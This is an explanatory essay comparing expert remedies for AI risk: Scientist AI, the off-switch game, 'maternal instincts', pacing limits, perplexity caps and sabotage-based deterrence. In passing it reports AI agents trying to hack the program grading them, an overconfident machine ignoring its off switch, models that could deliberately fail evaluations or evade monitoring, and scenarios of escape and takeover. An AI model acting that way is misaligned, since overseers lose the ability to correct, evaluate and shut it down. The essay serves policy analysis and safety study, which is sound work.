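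The proof does not cover honest mistakes, misuse, or agents built on top of the predictor. Misuse is a large omission, given that Bengio now thinks an AI-backed dictatorship is probably more likely than loss of control. He told Goldman that even a safe method could become "a tool of domination" if the wrong people controlled it. LawZero's board, which includes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, is meant to help prevent this, but it cannot control what others do with published research.

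### What LawZero asks governments for

Bengio mainly asks governments for money and computing power for Scientist AI. His research lab, LawZero, had raised about $35 million from donors by April 2026. Canada signed a letter of intent in February to back the lab, which planned to grow to more than 200 staff (Hemmadi, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand*, 2026). Canada and Germany also named LawZero's work as a possible area for cooperation (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026).

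Canada and Germany promised LawZero up to C$300 million in September (LawZero, 2026), which The Korea Times put at US$216 million. The money will pay for a Berlin office and computing infrastructure in Canada, according to *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Riehl, 2026). Nvidia donated computing resources to LawZero in July (LawZero, 2026), even though Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, dismisses Hinton's warnings. A company can support safer designs without accepting the scientists' diagnosis or any limit on its sales.

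This is a lot of money for a research project, but training a Scientist AI as large as the leading models would cost billions.

### A machine that is unsure what people want

Russell's design is older. He and his Berkeley colleagues, led by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, worked out its best-known example in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), and he explained the wider idea in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*.

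Engineers usually give a machine a fixed objective. A capable machine then has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve its objective while it is off. Russell would make satisfying people's preferences the machine's only objective but leave it uncertain what those preferences are. The machine would learn about them from what people do, including when they try to switch it off.

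Suppose the machine is considering an action. It estimates a 60 percent chance that the action would benefit its owner, worth +10, and a 40 percent chance that it would do harm, worth −10. The owner knows which would happen.

| What the machine does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Acts at once | (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × −10) = 2 |
| Switches itself off | 0 |
| Proposes the action and lets the owner switch it off | (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × 0) = 6 |

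Deferring is worth 4 more than acting because the owner will stop the action exactly when it would do harm. The machine therefore leaves the off switch alone without a separate rule about obedience.

This result requires that the machine really has the owner's preferences as its objective and is uncertain about them. It also requires that the owner knows whether the action is good, chooses accordingly, and can answer in time without any loss.

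People make mistakes, so suppose the owner makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth 6 − 10*e*, which is better than acting if the owner is wrong less than 40 percent of the time. But the advantage of deferring shrinks as the machine becomes more confident.

| Machine's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Defer to an owner who is never wrong | Defer to an owner who is wrong 5% of the time |
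|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 9 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |

In this example, the machine should defer only while it is more likely to be wrong than its owner. If it is 99 percent confident, it does better to ignore an owner who is wrong 5 percent of the time. This is fine if its confidence is justified, but a confident machine that has misunderstood people would ignore the off switch too. A superintelligence would probably be confident more often than a weaker system, so the argument offers less protection against the system people most need protection from.

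Engineers also don't know how to give a neural network this objective reliably. The network may instead learn one that only looks right in training, like the agent that went to the coin's old position. If the machine serves billions of people whose preferences conflict, Russell's approach also needs a way to weigh those preferences against each other.

Russell has asked for laws that fit this design. In 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that AI systems should have a kill switch, to be used if they break into other computers or copy themselves. The switch would only help if a capable machine didn't interfere with it, and Russell's theory is an attempt to ensure that. Under the risk limit he proposes, a developer would have to show that any system was safe enough, including one built to his own design. He therefore treats better design as a way for companies to meet a restriction.

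### An AI that cares about people

At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Hinton argued that people will eventually be unable to control superintelligence by force, because a system much cleverer than they are would find ways around any attempt to keep it submissive. The only example he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. He proposed giving AI something like "maternal instincts", so that it would protect people even after it became more powerful than they are. He admitted that he did not know how to do this technically.

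An AI that can rewrite its own code might remove a built-in maternal instinct. Hinton expects most would keep it, because a mother who loves her child does not want to stop. This is plausible if the instinct works as intended from the start, but an AI with a slightly wrong idea of care might protect that idea just as firmly.

Hinton's proposal gives up human control over AI, which Russell's tries to keep. A baby can get its mother's attention by crying, but she decides what happens, and she will overrule a child who wants to play with a knife. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who spoke at the same conference, objected to Hinton's framing and said that AI should preserve people's dignity and agency.

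LeCun was more sympathetic. Although he rejects Hinton's view of the danger, he said Hinton's idea was a simpler version of his own plan to build AI with fixed objectives and guardrails, including empathy and submission to people.

In Shanghai in July 2025, Hinton asked governments to set up an international network of institutes to study how to make AI benevolent. Countries would share what makes their AI good without having to share what makes it clever. He thought they would cooperate because none of them wants AI to take over. He has also said that companies should spend about a third of their computing power on safety, far more than they do now.

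In July 2026 he advised American state lawmakers to require good behaviour by design. This would turn his research aim into a legal duty, and regulators would need a way to tell whether companies had met it. But an AI that only pretends to care about people may pass the same tests as one that does, so lawmakers couldn't yet confirm that an AI was good. They could still require certain training methods or punish companies whose systems behave badly.

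### Turning a predictor into an agent

Scientist AI's designers acknowledge that a short program could turn it into an agent. The program would query the predictor for the action most likely to achieve some goal, carry out that action, feed the result back and repeat the process. It would supply the goal, the memory and the ability to act that LawZero had left out. Someone might do this without realising that they had built an agent.

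In a 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues proposed that a second copy of Scientist AI should check each question and answer, and refuse those that are too dangerous. This guardrail works as long as whoever runs the system leaves it in place, and Bengio conceded to 80,000 Hours that someone who wanted AI to replace humanity could remove it. Bengio and colleagues also wrote in the paper that technical solutions alone can't deal with these risks, and that laws and treaties are needed.

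Since then Bengio has put more weight on a different reply, that LawZero can build a safe agent itself. The agent would use the predictor to estimate how likely an action is to achieve the user's goal and also satisfy a safety goal. He said that much the same mathematics would give this agent similar guarantees, and that his earlier talks had focused too much on non-agentic AI.

The wording of the question would matter a lot. Suppose plan A has a 90 percent chance of achieving the goal and an 80 percent chance of being safe, while plan B has a 60 percent chance of achieving the goal and a 99.9 percent chance of being safe. If success and safety are independent, plan A has a 72 percent chance of achieving both, and plan B about 60 percent. An agent that picked the plan with the higher combined chance would choose plan A, despite its 20 percent chance of doing harm. The agent would still need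 the guardrail's separate limit on danger, and the proof published in July does not cover agents of this kind.

### Would anyone buy it?

Companies build agents because customers want work done. Bengio said in 2025 that agents were where companies could "make the fast buck", and he called the pressure to automate work "irresistible".

Responding to the 80,000 Hours interview, a commenter called Linch compared an army whose AI tells soldiers where to aim with an army whose AI fires the gun. The second army seems likely to win, even if both AIs are equally clever. Similarly, a firm that gets excellent advice from a predictor might lose to a firm staffed entirely by AI agents.

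The guardrail partly avoids this problem, because companies could add it to the agents they already sell. Bengio also thinks that Scientist AI could be more capable than ordinary models, since a system that understands causes should cope better with unfamiliar situations. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, doubted this, arguing that companies would surely be investing in the idea if it were true. Bengio replied that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that the companies were too busy competing to try a different method.

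LawZero plans to settle some of this by training small models with both methods on the same data and comparing them. Until it does, nobody has good evidence that honesty would make an AI more capable, or that it would have no drawbacks.

Restrictions could make safer designs easier to sell. If a regulator refused to license agents without a trustworthy guardrail, companies could no longer undercut their rivals by leaving it out. Bengio and his co-authors hope that safer designs will also make it easier for countries to agree on limits, because they could get many of AI's benefits safely.

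### Would it come in time?

LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a Canadian magazine article that promotes the project. By then companies may have automated much of AI research. LawZero can move faster by adjusting existing models to behave more like Scientist AI, but these models originally learned by imitating people, so the mathematical guarantees would not apply to them.

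Bengio does not claim that he will finish in time. He told 80,000 Hours that the stakes are high enough to justify trying several approaches without a guarantee of success. In October 2026 he published an open letter to AI researchers, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He wrote that he had "never been more confident" that his field was on a path to controllable AI, but also, "We need to slow down." He said that projects like his lacked time and people, and that he did not expect governments to regulate enough before it was too late.

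These statements are consistent, because someone can be confident that a problem has a solution and still doubt that anyone will find it in time. Bengio has never said that funding LawZero is an alternative to restricting the companies, though a minister who saw only the January headline about "a fix" could easily conclude that. Bengio treats Scientist AI as an addition to licences and treaties, just as Hinton wants caring AI as well as safety tests before release.

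Michael Dickens, another commenter on the interview, thinks Scientist AI would be more promising after a global ban on superintelligence. He imagines an honest predictor that gives a plan for building superintelligence an 88.5 percent chance of ending in disaster. A few sensible people would ask it about the risk and abandon the plan. Many others would never consult it, or would ask only how to build superintelligence. Still others would go ahead despite the warning because they feared that someone more reckless would build it first.

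Dickens expects Scientist AI would still end in everyone's death, though he considers it a better starting point than current methods. Bengio is far more hopeful about the design, but he too worries about a race. He wants a group of countries, democracies at first, to promise to develop advanced AI safely, share its benefits and never use it to dominate others.

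## Who prefers a coordinated slowdown or deterrence to a ban?

Many scientists at the AI companies want what they call pacing, which means slowing frontier development in coordination with rivals. This is looser than the promise Bengio hopes democracies will make. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and two co-authors doubted that rivals would hold back voluntarily and wanted governments to rely on threats of sabotage. Both groups took the danger seriously but argued against a halt.

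### A request for tools

*Pacing the Frontier*, which company employees signed in July 2026, asks only that the US government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI research. It does not ask anyone to slow down yet, and it names no date or level of ability at which anyone should. The signers wanted an "option to buy time" because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

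Some signers wanted more than this. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was in a "deadly race" and had to coordinate to slow it down. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote more cautiously of a "possible need for coordination mechanisms", but wanted AI companies to start designing them before the government got involved.

On 28 July, 267 of the 1,134 people on the *Pacing the Frontier* list were anonymous. Outsiders cannot judge the expertise of an anonymous signer, though an employee may have good reason to withhold their name.

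### Amodei's plan

Two months later, Amodei (2026) turned the request into a programme in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors (recursive self-improvement). The second is the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents also tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over the internet through a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

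He proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access, much like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in this way.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that everyone complies.

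Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The second needs government help, because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

Amodei writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and hack, so researchers could learn a lot from them in an extra year or two.

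This is a good argument for slowing down, but it doesn't count against stopping, because researchers could still study existing models under the draft treaty from Yudkowsky and Soares's institute or the pause that Hendrycks now wants. Amodei therefore needs other reasons to reject a halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever ceased to believe this.

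He also outlines an American law that would require companies to assess the risks of their models, submit the models to outside testing and let evaluators work inside the company. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release.

The most original part of the proposal is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. After finishing a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment.

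### What six weeks buys

Anthropic has also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns by predicting text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei says that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained network. No incident had prompted the delay. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

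The delay may substantially affect Anthropic's position in the race but do little for anyone else's safety. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, modelled the delay and found that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's staff can keep improving their methods during the delay, with help from the models they already have, and use the better methods when training starts in January.

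A waiting period does more because it slows the process by which AI builds better AI, and it applies again to each new model. The group estimates that a 14-day wait, if the rule stayed in force, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay them by about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. These estimates are very uncertain, and those for the longer wait generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

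The forecasters disagree with Amodei mainly about how much time safety research needs. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland and his colleagues think the research will take many years. They want AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, followed by a hard push for an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, they would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

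Even on Amodei's estimate, American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so the United States could not easily slow down alone. A two-year slowdown would use up the entire lead. An agreement with China is therefore close to essential, although it is the last of his three steps and the one he has least power to bring about.

### A limit on how well models predict text

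OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's second essay. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, write that keeping people in control is a reason both to build AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would rise in steps, and developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before each step.

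The proposed limit, like a licence, can still stop a company that lacks good evidence of safety. Downes (2026), in the commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, is therefore too harsh in dismissing the proposal as a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". But much depends on who judges the evidence. The 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, which Altman declined to sign, would have left that judgement to scientists and the public.

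A limit also needs a unit of measurement. OpenAI's chief scientist had suggested perplexity eight days earlier (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen.

Suppose the next three words of a text are "closed the door", and a model gives these words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 as it reaches each one. Multiplied together, they make 1/64. The cube root of 1/64 is 1/4, which is the model's average probability per word, and its perplexity is the inverse, 4. The model is as unsure as someone choosing among four equally likely words each time. A better model might give probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4. These multiply to 1/16, so its perplexity is about 2.5. For a text of N words, the formula is:

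perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of this number, called log-perplexity or loss. It is about 1.39 for the first model and 0.92 for the second. Real models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The table uses OpenAI's figures as reported in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and its last column is based on the assumption that they are natural logarithms.

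| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Level where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 |

Pachocki wants companies to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until people can understand and monitor AI well enough. One advantage over a compute cap is that a perplexity limit also captures progress from better algorithms, which lower perplexity even without extra chips. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic has disclosed training most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 FLOP, so Aguirre's proposed cap of 10^27 would not have affected those models.

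However, nobody knows how dangerous a model with a given perplexity is. A fall of only 0.4, from 2.5 to 2.1, separates GPT-4 from a model that does new mathematics. In a comment quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Yudkowsky points out that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which value. Companies could therefore set a precise limit of 0.70 without knowing whether it was safe.

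### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December by publishing his company's own loss figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls Pachocki's disclosure valuable and wants to work with him on shared measures, but he thinks a limit based on loss has three drawbacks.

The most serious problem is that loss only reflects pretraining. The next stage, reinforcement learning, can make a model far more capable without changing its loss. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives some of Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

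OpenAI's own graph supports him. Mowshowitz notes that it shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. If the companies had agreed in 2023 to stay at GPT-4's level of pretraining, OpenAI could have made most of its progress over those years without breaking the agreement.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure this gap using models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, ability rose about half as fast (plausibly 35 to 75 percent as fast) as it did among the best downloadable models overall. A cap on perplexity could therefore at most halve the speed of progress, if the result also holds for the leading companies' private models, which Ivanov says is far from certain. Companies that could no longer improve pretraining might also put more effort into everything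 else.

Kaplan's second objection is that companies could cheat by training a model in a way that worsens its loss without making it less capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the absurd but clear example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It would assign "zebra" a probability of zero, making the whole product in the formula zero and the perplexity infinite, but it would still be very useful. Auditors would spot this trick, but they might miss subtler ones or disagree over what counts as cheating.

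The third objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely than pretraining to produce AI with aims its makers did not intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which models earn rewards, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan would keep track of loss but add three other measures: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer than loss to what people fear, but the first two depend on tests that a model could deliberately fail. A raw pretrained model has had less opportunity to learn to do that.

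Larsen and colleagues accept most of the objections but still support a perplexity limit as one part of a slowdown. They worry more that researchers would keep discovering better algorithms that the limit stopped companies from using. A company that broke the limit, or any company once the limit ended, could use all these discoveries at once and leap ahead. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also restrict research on pretraining algorithms, which is close to the research ban in the draft treaty.

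### Why companies don't just slow down

People who want a halt suspect AI companies of asking governments to do what the companies could do themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticises Anthropic's "race to the top" strategy of competing at the frontier while adopting careful practices that it hopes rivals will copy. Amodei admits that the strategy works best for a company in the lead and that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz thinks the careful practices don't justify that acceleration if even the best company's practices are far too weak.

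A company that stopped alone would probably achieve little, since its rivals are only months behind. But the complaint is harder to answer when the step is smaller. Amodei thinks the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted a wait of 14 days. It could wait 60 days without a law, though that would weaken its position somewhat.

The same critics say that pacing limits what companies release more than what they develop. Krueger's moratorium would end frontier development, while a company that postpones a launch or a training run can keep its researchers working on the next system. The criticism is fair to Anthropic's six-week delay, but it fits Amodei's proposed law less well, because the government could also block training and internal use. Roger Dearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, says Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from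 improving its models to making them safe. That should slow development, though he doesn't say by how much.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Amodei wants democracies to keep their lead over China and use it to proceed carefully. Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety organised the 2023 statement on extinction, argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that trying to turn such a lead into dominance would invite attack. He wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI.

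A country about to build a superintelligence endangers every other country if it loses control of the system. If it keeps control, it may gain weapons that let it dominate the others. Its rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project either way. They could secretly sabotage its training runs, launch cyberattacks or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. A government that expects this has little reason to try for dominance.

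The authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers hold back because each could destroy the other even after being attacked. They think the AI superpowers are already in this position because large AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. To keep it stable, they say, governments should tell each other how they would escalate, let rivals see what happens inside data centres, and build them far from cities so an attack would kill fewer people.

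Deterrence works on governments but not on terrorists, so *Superintelligence Strategy* also proposes tighter control of the technology. Governments would track advanced chips, some of which could report their location, and stop smugglers from selling them. AI companies would protect their model weights from theft and block dangerous requests.

Countries would meanwhile keep competing. The authors want the United States to make more of its own chips, so that a war over Taiwan would not cut off its supply, and to use AI in its economy and armed forces. They would let AI improve a great deal as long as no country tried to use it for a decisive advantage over the others.

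"Superintelligence Strategy" rejects a voluntary moratorium because armies want some of the abilities, such as hacking, that are supposed to trigger the pause. Without reliable verification, each government would also suspect the others of continuing in secret and would do so itself. This objection is strong against a promise between companies but weaker against the draft treaty, which has inspectors and, like MAIM, keeps sabotage as a last resort.

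### Would the threat work?

A government can only stop a project it knows about, and a better algorithm is much harder to spot than a large data centre. Jason Ross Arnold, an American political scientist, argued in 2025 that rivals' progress is harder to observe than the MAIM paper acknowledges. A government might miss a breakthrough, or mistake harmless work for a threat and attack. Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja had already replied to similar doubts by pointing out that spies can hack engineers' phones and read a company's internal messages.

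Sabotage may also fail to deter. A secret attack works best if the victim blames faulty equipment, but then the victim doesn't learn that rivals will punish the next attempt. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant for months before anyone identified it. Iran replaced them and went on enriching uranium. A government could also make the opposite mistake and blame a rival for damage done by criminals or an escaped AI.

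Many critics of MAIM, including researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, worry most about escalation. Under mutual assured destruction, each side can keep the peace by doing nothing, but MAIM may require a country to strike first, at a project that has not yet hurt anyone, and the project's owner may well strike back.

The threatened punishment is also mild compared with nuclear retaliation, which could destroy a country's cities. A country whose AI project was stopped would lose some data centres, and it could build more. If rivals had a 70 percent chance of noticing a secret project in time and an 80 percent chance of stopping it once they noticed, their overall chance of stopping it would be 56 percent, leaving the project a 44 percent chance of success. A government that expected superintelligence to decide who rules the world might accept those odds. Its rivals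 would then have to keep attacking for as long as it kept trying.

Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. This shows that governments think about preventive attacks, but the United States did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

Hendrycks himself has since gone beyond deterrence and competition, with his call in November for a pause.

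## Why do they choose different remedies, and which remedies can be combined?

Hendrycks argued against a moratorium in 2025 but called for a pause in 2026, saying that the companies had spent years blocking narrower rules. That is a judgement about politics, and someone could accept or reject it without changing their mind about how dangerous AI is.

Scientists who agree on the problem can still disagree about how likely a catastrophe is if nobody acts, and whether researchers can solve alignment in time. They can also disagree about whether countries can check on their rivals, what people would lose through delay, and what governments will accept.

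### What a survey of experts can explain

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Only 111 replied. Two-thirds were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent were safety researchers. They rated their agreement with nine statements and said when people should build AGI, which the survey defined as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists.

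The answers formed two clusters. Respondents in the first saw AI as a tool that people control, and they tended to think that the catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always switch off a system that misbehaves. Respondents in the second expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control. On a scale from 1 to 5, people who wanted AGI soon rated the statement about switching AI off 3.4 on average, and people who never wanted AGI rated it 1.8.

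So these experts mostly chose a timetable that matched their view of the danger. This helps explain why LeCun and Hinton want different things, but not why Hinton and Yudkowsky do, since both reject the idea that AI is a mere tool. The survey reached only about ten safety researchers, most of whom wanted AGI "eventually, but not soon". Bengio and Soares could both give that answer, although Bengio is trying to build a safe system now and Soares wants a halt that may last decades.

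Field suspects that some experts are sceptical because they don't know the arguments. Sixty-three percent of the experts surveyed had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it. This is the idea behind Hinton's worry that an AI would seek control as a step towards almost any goal. Experts who knew the term better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), and people who already worry may read more about the subject. Reading a short text on AI risk barely changed anyone's answers.

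The survey also shows that a general statement of concern reveals little about a person's views on the risks. Seventy-seven percent of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, yet 43 percent thought that people generally overstate them. At least a fifth must have agreed with both.

### One danger, two requests

Suppose two scientists agree exactly on the danger, and each scores a remedy by multiplying the chance that governments will adopt it by the share of the risk it would then remove. The numbers in this example are invented.

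| Remedy | Chance of adoption | Share of risk removed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 5% | 90% | 0.045 |
| Licensing, if the tests work fairly well | 40% | 20% | 0.08 |
| Licensing, if the tests miss most dangers | 40% | 5% | 0.02 |

A scientist should ask for licensing if they think it would remove more than about 11 percent of the risk, and for a ban if they think it would remove less. Nobody can measure the effect of licensing precisely enough to tell whether it would remove 5 percent or 20 percent.

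The table does not include the total risk. Whether the chance of extinction is 10 percent or 90 percent, it multiplies every score by the same amount and leaves the order unchanged. The scientists' different estimates of this risk therefore can't by themselves explain their choices.

Estimates of the chance of catastrophe matter when a remedy has drawbacks. Suppose a ban would remove nine-tenths of the risk but delay new medicines and other benefits, and a scientist considers this loss as bad as adding 2 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. The ban is worthwhile if that chance is 10 percent, because it removes 9 points, but not if the chance is 1 percent, because it removes only 0.9 points. Scientists with high estimates also tend to have a low opinion of mild remedies. Yudkowsky puts the chance above 95 percent because he thinks alignment is extremely hard, and anyone who thinks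 so will doubt that a licensing test could tell a safe system from a dangerous one.

The chance of adoption isn't fixed either. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* admits that governments would not sign its proposed treaty today, but expects leaders to become willing once they understand the danger. In the example, campaigners would have to raise the ban's chance of adoption from 5 percent to about 9 percent to make it the better request.

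Scientists can also ask for both. If the two campaigns don't affect each other, and licensing only matters when the ban fails, the combined score is 0.045 + (0.95 × 0.08), or about 0.12, which is higher than the score for either request alone. But if talk of a ban put politicians off the whole subject and cut licensing's chances from 40 percent to 15 percent, the combined score would fall to about 0.07, which is lower than the score for licensing alone.

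William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the effective altruism movement, thinks he has seen a call for a ban hurt people who were asking for something else. He once tried to persuade someone who took the risk of an AI takeover very seriously, and who could have doubled philanthropic spending on AI safety, to start giving. He failed because this person took "AI safety" to mean stopping AI, which they thought would never happen. MacAskill guesses that an article Yudkowsky wrote for TIME was a large part of the reason, though this is one anecdote about one potential donor.

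### Can researchers solve alignment in time?

MacAskill reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book on Twitter when it came out in September 2025. He called the risk of an AI takeover enormously important but rejected the book's proposal to outlaw the race to more capable AI. He thought a ban was extremely unlikely and a distraction from more practical work. He also thought it could backfire, because stopping the leaders would let others catch up, leaving more competitors if the race resumed before anyone had solved alignment.

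Rob Bensinger, who works at Soares's institute, wrote a reply that interpreted MacAskill as telling governments to let companies build superintelligence. Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, told Bensinger that this was a misreading, and MacAskill agreed. MacAskill puts the risk of AI takeover at 1 to 10 percent. He wants to try everything that helps a little, including monitoring computing power and developing ways to slow AI down later.

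Their main remaining disagreement was about alignment. MacAskill thinks people can align a system slightly less capable than a human, use it to help align a slightly better one, and continue step by step, rather than having to align a superintelligence directly. Bensinger answered that the companies don't understand why their systems misbehave and only patch the symptoms, so extra time would help them about as much as ten more years would have helped the alchemists. He also said MacAskill's approach works only if several assumptions all hold, such as steady progress and careful companies. Even someone 90 percent sure of the whole set would be accepting a 10 percent chance of ruin.

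The treaty proposal adds that early AI helpers may not be able to solve alignment quickly. More capable ones would have a better chance, but building them increases the risk that their research is supposed to remove.

MacAskill's best reply is that Bensinger has shown only that current work might be insufficient. If that work reduces the risk at all, a global moratorium is not the only thing that makes a difference. This seems right. A 10 percent chance of ruin would justify strong measures, but it would not show that weaker ones are useless. MacAskill still has to show that his easier measures would remove a worthwhile share of the risk. In the invented example, he believes roughly the 20 percent figure and Bensinger roughly the 5 percent figure.

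Bensinger came to think that he and MacAskill agreed on most of what mattered for policy, if Shlegeris and others had described MacAskill's views correctly. Both would want governments closely involved, with extensive monitoring of computing power and the option of a slowdown. But MacAskill also said he leaned slightly towards speeding AI up for now. He expects AI to improve much faster once it automates its own research, and he thinks reaching that point sooner, while chips are scarcer, would make the jump smaller and alert society earlier. That argument is weaker now that company employees say they may be close to automating AI research, because little time remains to speed up.

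Other readers also accepted much of the book's argument without its remedy. *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, whose title uses the book's initials, calls its first two parts the best explanation of the danger for a general audience, but says that it makes poor recommendations. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, says the book leaves three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would actually defeat people, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. The third may matter most for the choice of remedy, because governments can start with licences and tighten them if smaller disasters come first, but have to stop AI development in advance if there is no warning.

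### Rivals and the price of waiting

Anyone who wants a treaty must believe that rivals can be held to it. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) compares the conditions for an agreement on AI with those for successful agreements on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and finds them worse for AI on most of eight dimensions. The comparison is qualitative and the paper preliminary. The paper also shows mathematically that if each country gains by racing whatever the others do, but all would be better off if all held back, the only stable outcome of a single round is that everyone races.

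Roussel and colleagues, who defend a moratorium, would not dispute this. In their model, a government that fears catastrophe enough does better by pausing when its rival pauses, so Dasdan's first condition fails. The two papers differ mainly over how much governments fear catastrophe.

Dasdan also says that agreements get harder as more countries join, because each country keeps all the gain from cheating but suffers only a share of the harm. This applies to many dangers from AI, such as crime or unemployment, but not to extinction, because no country's loss gets smaller when others die too. Even so, adding countries raises the chance that at least one government won't believe in the danger. But according to the treaty proposal, if only the United States and China stopped, another country would probably catch up with them within a couple of years.

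Amodei thinks the benefits of AI are too great to give up through a halt, and that researchers need capable models to study. The treaty's drafters worry more about delay, because controls have to be more intrusive once dangerous models exist and the hardware has spread. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) cites forecasts that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold within two years and a hundredfold by 2030, which would leave inspectors who start later with far more to find.

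### Which catastrophe they fear most

Scientists who fully agreed on the probabilities could still disagree about remedies, because a remedy can reduce one danger and increase another. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* compares four courses. In the first, countries build the means to stop AI and then use them. In the second, the US government races to build advanced AI and gain control over it worldwide. The third is close to today's light regulation. In the fourth, countries hold each other back by threatening sabotage.

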